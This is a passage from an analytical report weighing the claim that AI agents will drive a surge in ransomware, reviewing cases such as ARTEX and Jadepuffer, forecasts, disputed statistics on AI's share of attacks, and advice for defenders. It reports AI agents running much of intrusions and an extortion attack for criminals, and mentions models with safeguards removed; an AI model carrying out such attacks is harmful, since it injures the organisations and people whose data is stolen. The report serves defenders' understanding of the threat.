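The harm was serious. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the FBI's text, describes the theft of about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions and attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 customer accounts after a compromise at the software company ConnectWise. Researchers also found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, but some may belong to legitimate testers, and the number of panels is not a count of attacks.

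However, the FBI described intrusions that ended in data theft and did not mention encryption, either then or in its follow-up on 5 December. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) called ARTEX one example of a broader shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks", but gave no number of incidents. Agents are therefore helping criminals break into many organisations at once, but the known cases do not yet show agents helping them carry out big game ransomware attacks on that scale.

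### Ransomware numbers from 2024 to 2026

ThreatDown counted 8% more known ransomware attacks in 2025, after a 13% rise in 2024. It called 2025 the worst year on record, but growth had slowed, and attacks should have risen sharply if agents had transformed ransomware that year. One of the two worst months was February, when CL0P's bulk data theft was adding hundreds of victims, well before the first known agent cases. Chainalysis estimated a far larger rise for 2025, of 50%, so the slowdown is uncertain.

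Growth in 2026 looks much faster. NCC Group recorded 894 victim listings in July, 22% more than in June and the most in any month of the year to that point, according to Campus Technology. GuidePoint's figures imply that gangs named roughly 70% more victims in the third quarter than a year earlier.

The timing fits Stockley's argument, as does the fact that most of the increase came from new gangs, since agents could help inexperienced criminals get started. But there are other possible explanations. ThreatDown attributed the earlier spread of small gangs to police action against large ones and to the easy availability of ransomware for hire. The websites where gangs name their victims do not show how the attackers carried out the attacks, and estimates of AI's share are disputed. Jadepuffer can account for hardly any of July's increase, because Sysdig described an attack on only one victim.

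### The forecasts for 2026 and January 2027

In February 2026 ThreatDown expected agents to "mature into fully autonomous ransomware pipelines" during the year, operating "at a scale that exceeds anything seen in the ransomware ecosystem to date". Jadepuffer was nearly autonomous once running, but small and botched. ARTEX has scale, but its known cases are data theft. No known case combines autonomous ransomware with scale, so the forecast will be missed unless one comes to light in the next few weeks. It was wrong more about the pace than the direction, since an agent did run most of an extortion attack in 2026, which the *International AI Safety Report* had not found in any earlier case.

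The same report forecast that criminals would adopt exploits discovered by AI. Sivesind recounts that in May, Google identified what it believed to be the first previously unknown flaw that criminals had found and exploited with AI's help. Google disrupted the campaign before the criminals could use the exploit widely. This case is early evidence for the forecast, but it doesn't show widespread adoption.

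The July 2026 forecast runs until January 2027 and will be difficult to score, because "Mythos-class" has no agreed definition and ThreatDown said only that such AI "could" reach criminals. Criminals would most likely get it as a downloadable model. Anthropic's chief executive expected Chinese models of comparable ability to be widely available within six to 12 months, and criminals can already choose from thousands of models with the safeguards removed.

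The tools for using such a model have arrived before the model itself. In mid-2026 ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* (2026) reported that the company had not yet seen packaged toolkits for agent attacks on sale. By November the FBI was warning about a commercial version of ARTEX, which works with almost any language model. Most of the attackers the FBI had studied were using cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so a more capable model could make ARTEX considerably more dangerous.

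## How other security researchers responded

Few security researchers have responded to Stockley by name. Most whose views are relevant to his argument were discussing AI and cybercrime in general. Two of them, Chris Betz of Amazon Web Services and Vincenzo Ciancaglini of the security company Trend Micro, appeared alongside him in an April 2025 article in MIT Technology Review.

His employer has had more direct replies. In July 2026 Sivesind asked executives at five security companies about ThreatDown's new report, and none of them disputed its main claim, that AI cuts the time, cost and skill an attack requires. Margaret Cunningham of Darktrace, the most cautious of the five, said some of the new models' abilities "may not live up to early expectations" and worried more about the extra work for defenders. Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio went further than ThreatDown, predicting that hundreds of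 specialised agents would attack a company at the same time. All five companies sell security products, so their executives' agreement adds little independent support.

### Whether AI changes attacks or speeds them up

Betz thinks AI mainly accelerates existing techniques, and ThreatDown agrees. The company says agents follow human attackers' playbooks, and its July report found no new tactics. They disagree about how many more attacks the acceleration will produce.

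Sophos has looked for new kinds of attack in its casework and among more than 625,000 customer organisations. Its *AI Security 2026 Report* (2026) describes the evidence for entirely new types as "limited rather than absent". The company did find a large change in speed. Its chief technology officer, John Peterson, said, "What has changed is the clock," and Sophos (2026) announced that attackers were using AI to shorten their work from weeks to days.

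Stockley expects ransomware to grow because an operator who needs days for an attack that used to take weeks can take on several times as many victims. This only follows if the operator would have spent the saved time working. If intruders used to spend much of those weeks waiting, a shorter attack gives defenders less time to notice but adds few victims. The security company Securin analysed thousands of victims of 117 criminal groups and concluded that AI was increasing the scale of ransomware and making it easier to enter the business, without fully automating attacks, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ransomware Report Finds AI Accelerating, Not Replacing Human-Led Attacks*.

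Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry outbreak in 2017, rejects the idea that AI has brought attacks to "machine speed". In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), a post on his blog MalwareTech, he argues that attacks have spread without human direction for decades. The Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet within a day in 1988, and SQL Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds in 2003. Language models are slow by comparison, and Hutchins says WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

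These examples show that fast, automated attacks are not new, but they don't refute Stockley's argument, which is about attacks that need judgement. A worm can't work out which server holds a company's most valuable data or how much the company could afford to pay. Agents don't need a worm's speed to do that work. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours in the AI Security Institute's test, which would be far too slow for a worm but quick for a gang whose attacks can take weeks.

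One of Hutchins's examples supports Stockley. Emotet, a network of hijacked computers that ransomware gangs used to break into organisations, had infected 1.6 million systems, many of them in companies, by the time it was taken down in January 2021. Gangs had plenty of automated access, but they attacked far fewer organisations than that. Many of the infected computers were probably not worth a ransom, but the gap still suggests that a shortage of skilled labour for the work after the break-in limited the number of attacks.

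Hutchins also says most criminals are not adopting generative AI, "at least not yet". This is a more serious problem for Stockley's argument. Hutchins says criminals want tools that are cheap, good enough and easy to maintain, and that they usually buy them as a ready-made service. He has studied criminals' internal systems for more than a decade, so he has seen evidence that most commentators have not. But criminals' preference for ready-made tools could speed up their adoption of agents once somebody packages them. ARTEX is already such a package, and the FBI warned about it ten weeks after Hutchins's post.

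Stockley's point about hype is better supported. Security companies and technology news sites spent weeks discussing PromptLock, "the first AI-powered ransomware", which turned out to be a New York University research project that no criminal had used. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* recounts how analysts mistook the prototype for real malware. Md Raz, the doctoral student who led the project, nevertheless warned that real attackers were probably developing something similar.

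### When agents will run whole attacks

In April 2025 Ciancaglini could not say when fully autonomous attacks would arrive, but he said there might be a sudden jump. Because he gave no date, his forecast can't be judged on timing. The possibility of a jump has held up well for the models' abilities, which improved suddenly in the AI Security Institute's test, but it is less clear that criminals' use of agents will jump in the same way.

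Heather Adkins of Google, Gadi Evron of the AI security company Knostic and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier came closer to Stockley's view. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), they argued that AI can "turn rare expertise into commodity capabilities", which is very close to his claim about the shortage of skilled attackers. They added that an agent can be useful without outperforming a person at the whole job, if it excels in speed, scale, scope or sophistication.

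They also wrote that agents already rivalled and sometimes surpassed elite human hackers, which went beyond the evidence from real attacks at the time. For example, they described the GTG-2002 extortion campaign as automating the entire process, although the agent had needed much human direction. They were more careful about the future, calling their scenarios speculation and accepting that attacks might not develop as they feared.

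A year later Bob McArdle, director of cybercrime research at TrendAI, still expected the main change to come in the following year. *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (Coker, 2026) reports his talk in Dublin on 11 November. Gangs had so far used AI mostly to work faster, for instance by picking out the most important data in a victim's network. Some had chatbots handle the first stages of negotiation. But the overall process, from buying access to threatening to publish stolen data, had stayed the same.

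McArdle expects tools such as ARTEX to change this in 2027. If almost anyone can break into a badly protected system, access brokers will earn less from selling a simple way in, and he thinks they will offer more powerful access inside the network instead. He also expects more gangs, with large ones taking over small ones, and a growing trade in stolen data, which could bring in money even when victims refuse to pay.

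McArdle's date is a year later than ThreatDown's, which was a year later than the one Malwarebytes first gave for a revolution in criminal tactics, so some scepticism about "next year" is reasonable. But he has better evidence than the earlier forecasters had, because criminals are now using a tool that runs several intrusions at once.

### How many ransomware attacks use AI

Published figures for AI's share of ransomware range from 40% to 84%, largely because the studies measure different things. The lowest and highest figures both come from Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), a survey by a company that sells protection for login and identity systems. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at about 81%. When the security company Proofpoint (2026) surveyed victims, 65% said AI had made the attack more effective.

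| Source | Figure | What counts as AI use | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues | 81% of attacks | Any attack by a gang labelled "AI-enabled" | The researchers |
| Semperis | 84% of attacks | Attackers "weaponized AI in some way" | Victims' IT and security staff |
| Semperis | 40% of victims | An "AI-based ransomware attack" | Victims' IT and security staff |
| Proofpoint | 65% of victims | AI made the attack more effective | Victims |

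The 81% figure, usually rounded to 80%, came from a working paper by two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of the security company Safe Security. They attributed 2,272 of 2,811 attacks to AI-enabled criminals. That 2,272 equals the total they list for eight gangs, so they counted every attack by those gangs, whether or not AI was involved.

The larger number exactly equals the sum of the 2024 attacks that a later table lists for ten gangs, so it appears to leave out every other gang. Check Point Research counted about 420 victims a month in mid-2024, which implies roughly 5,000 for the year. The eight gangs' share of that would be about 45%, but even this would only measure how active those gangs were. The later table also describes all ten gangs as "AI-associated", so the paper's own method could have produced an answer of 100%.

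The evidence for labelling the gangs was weak as well. For four of the eight, the reference beside the gang's name is a general profile from the US government's cybersecurity agency. The paper treated launching ransomware at night or at weekends as a sign that AI was making decisions autonomously, though SamSam's human operators attacked at night years earlier. It even called WannaCry AI-powered, while Hutchins uses the same worm to show that automated attacks don't need AI.

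The figure spread before anyone examined it closely. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that September that it "isn't theoretical". Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who works on real incidents, then criticised the paper, and Hutchins mocked its methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT Sloan removed the paper from its website and said a revised version was coming, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

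*MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont as saying that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". He pointed out that incident responders still traced most break-ins to stolen credentials and unpatched devices. This is good evidence against the 80% claim but weaker evidence against Stockley's, because it concerns how intruders get in, and agents could also carry out the later stages of an attack. It also predates the cases of 2026.

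*AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (Sganga, 2026) drew attention to the 84% figure in October 2026. The figure came from a Semperis survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries. Semperis applies it to attacks, while Sganga applies it to victims. These differ because 69% of the organisations had suffered more than one attack in a year. Either way, the figure depends on what victims believed, and victims rarely see how attackers work. AI involvement "in some way" could also include using a chatbot to polish a fraudulent email, which would save a gang very little labour.

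The sample was unusual too. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* that every respondent's organisation had suffered at least one successful attack, and that 59% had paid a ransom. Only about a fifth of recent cases at Coveware and GuidePoint ended in payment. The survey's figure may be higher partly because an organisation attacked several times counts as having paid even if it paid only once, but the survey probably does not represent the cases that incident responders see.

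Bitdefender's experience suggests a much lower figure for agents. Baciu described the September 2026 attack on European schools as the first ransomware case the company had investigated in which a person and an AI agent appeared to share the work. If agents were active in most attacks, a large security company would have seen such a case long before then. The 84% is easier to believe if most of it is minor help with emails and research. None of these surveys measured how much of the attackers' work agents had taken over, which is what matters for Stockley's argument.

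### Advice for defenders

In his interview with Vasquez, Stockley advised organisations to use automation to keep their "attack surface", the systems an intruder could reach, as small as possible. He said this would also free security staff for more important work, and that investment in defensive AI agents would come later. ThreatDown's July 2026 report recommended automatic patching, round-the-clock monitoring by an in-house team or a managed detection service, and searching for AI tools that employees use without permission.

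Hutchins argues that the defences needed against even the fastest attacks already exist and that "absolutely none of them require AI". This conflicts with only one of Stockley's recommendations, the use of defensive agents. A business can follow the others without AI, by removing exposed systems, installing patches automatically and having people watch its network at night. Varadarajan disagrees with Hutchins more clearly than Stockley does. He calls for "AI fighting AI" and says defences that merely react cannot keep up.

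Recent cases support the advice to expose fewer systems. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) reports that, among ransomware cases where investigators could tell how the attackers got in, the share that began with an exploited external service doubled to 28% in the third quarter, though most still began some other way. Identity systems also need attention. Semperis, which sells products for this problem, found that attackers had compromised identity systems in 87% of attacks, but that only half of the victims had dedicated backups of them.

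Hutchins's argument may be weakest on patching. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, released 423 bug fixes in April 2026 after getting early access to Claude Mythos, compared with 31 a year earlier. ThreatDown warns that criminals can study each fix to learn how to exploit the flaw it repairs. Organisations that are slow to patch could become less safe for a time, even as software improves. Cunningham told Sivesind that finding a flaw is easier than deciding whether it matters in a particular company and whether the patch will break something else. People still do most of this work.

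Ordinary automation can install patches but can't make all of those decisions, so AI may eventually become necessary. Adkins, Evron and Schneier imagine organisations using agents to find and repair flaws without waiting for the software's maker, though they acknowledge that this raises questions about whether the repairs are correct and who is liable. This would be a reason to use AI to maintain software, but it would not prove the vendors' claim that only AI can stop an AI-driven intruder, which is the main claim Hutchins disputes.

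The AI Security Institute's test had no defenders on duty, so it did not measure how well human monitoring works against the newest models. But if attacks now take hours, a company that checks its alerts only in the morning may find out too late. The case for monitoring at night is therefore reasonable, whether the company hires its own analysts or pays for a service.

Malwarebytes sells such a service through ThreatDown, which gives it a reason to emphasise alarming cases and short deadlines. Its inflated description of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign and its six-month warning fit that incentive. But some of the best evidence for Stockley's argument comes from the AI Security Institute and the FBI, which don't sell security products.

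A company's commercial interest doesn't determine what it says. Sophos also sells managed detection and response, yet it introduced *Nowhere, man* (2026) by saying that the headlines about AI had not brought "a sea change for practical defense". Betz's employer, Amazon, also has a commercial interest, since it sells cloud computing and benefits when customers believe that familiar defences still work.
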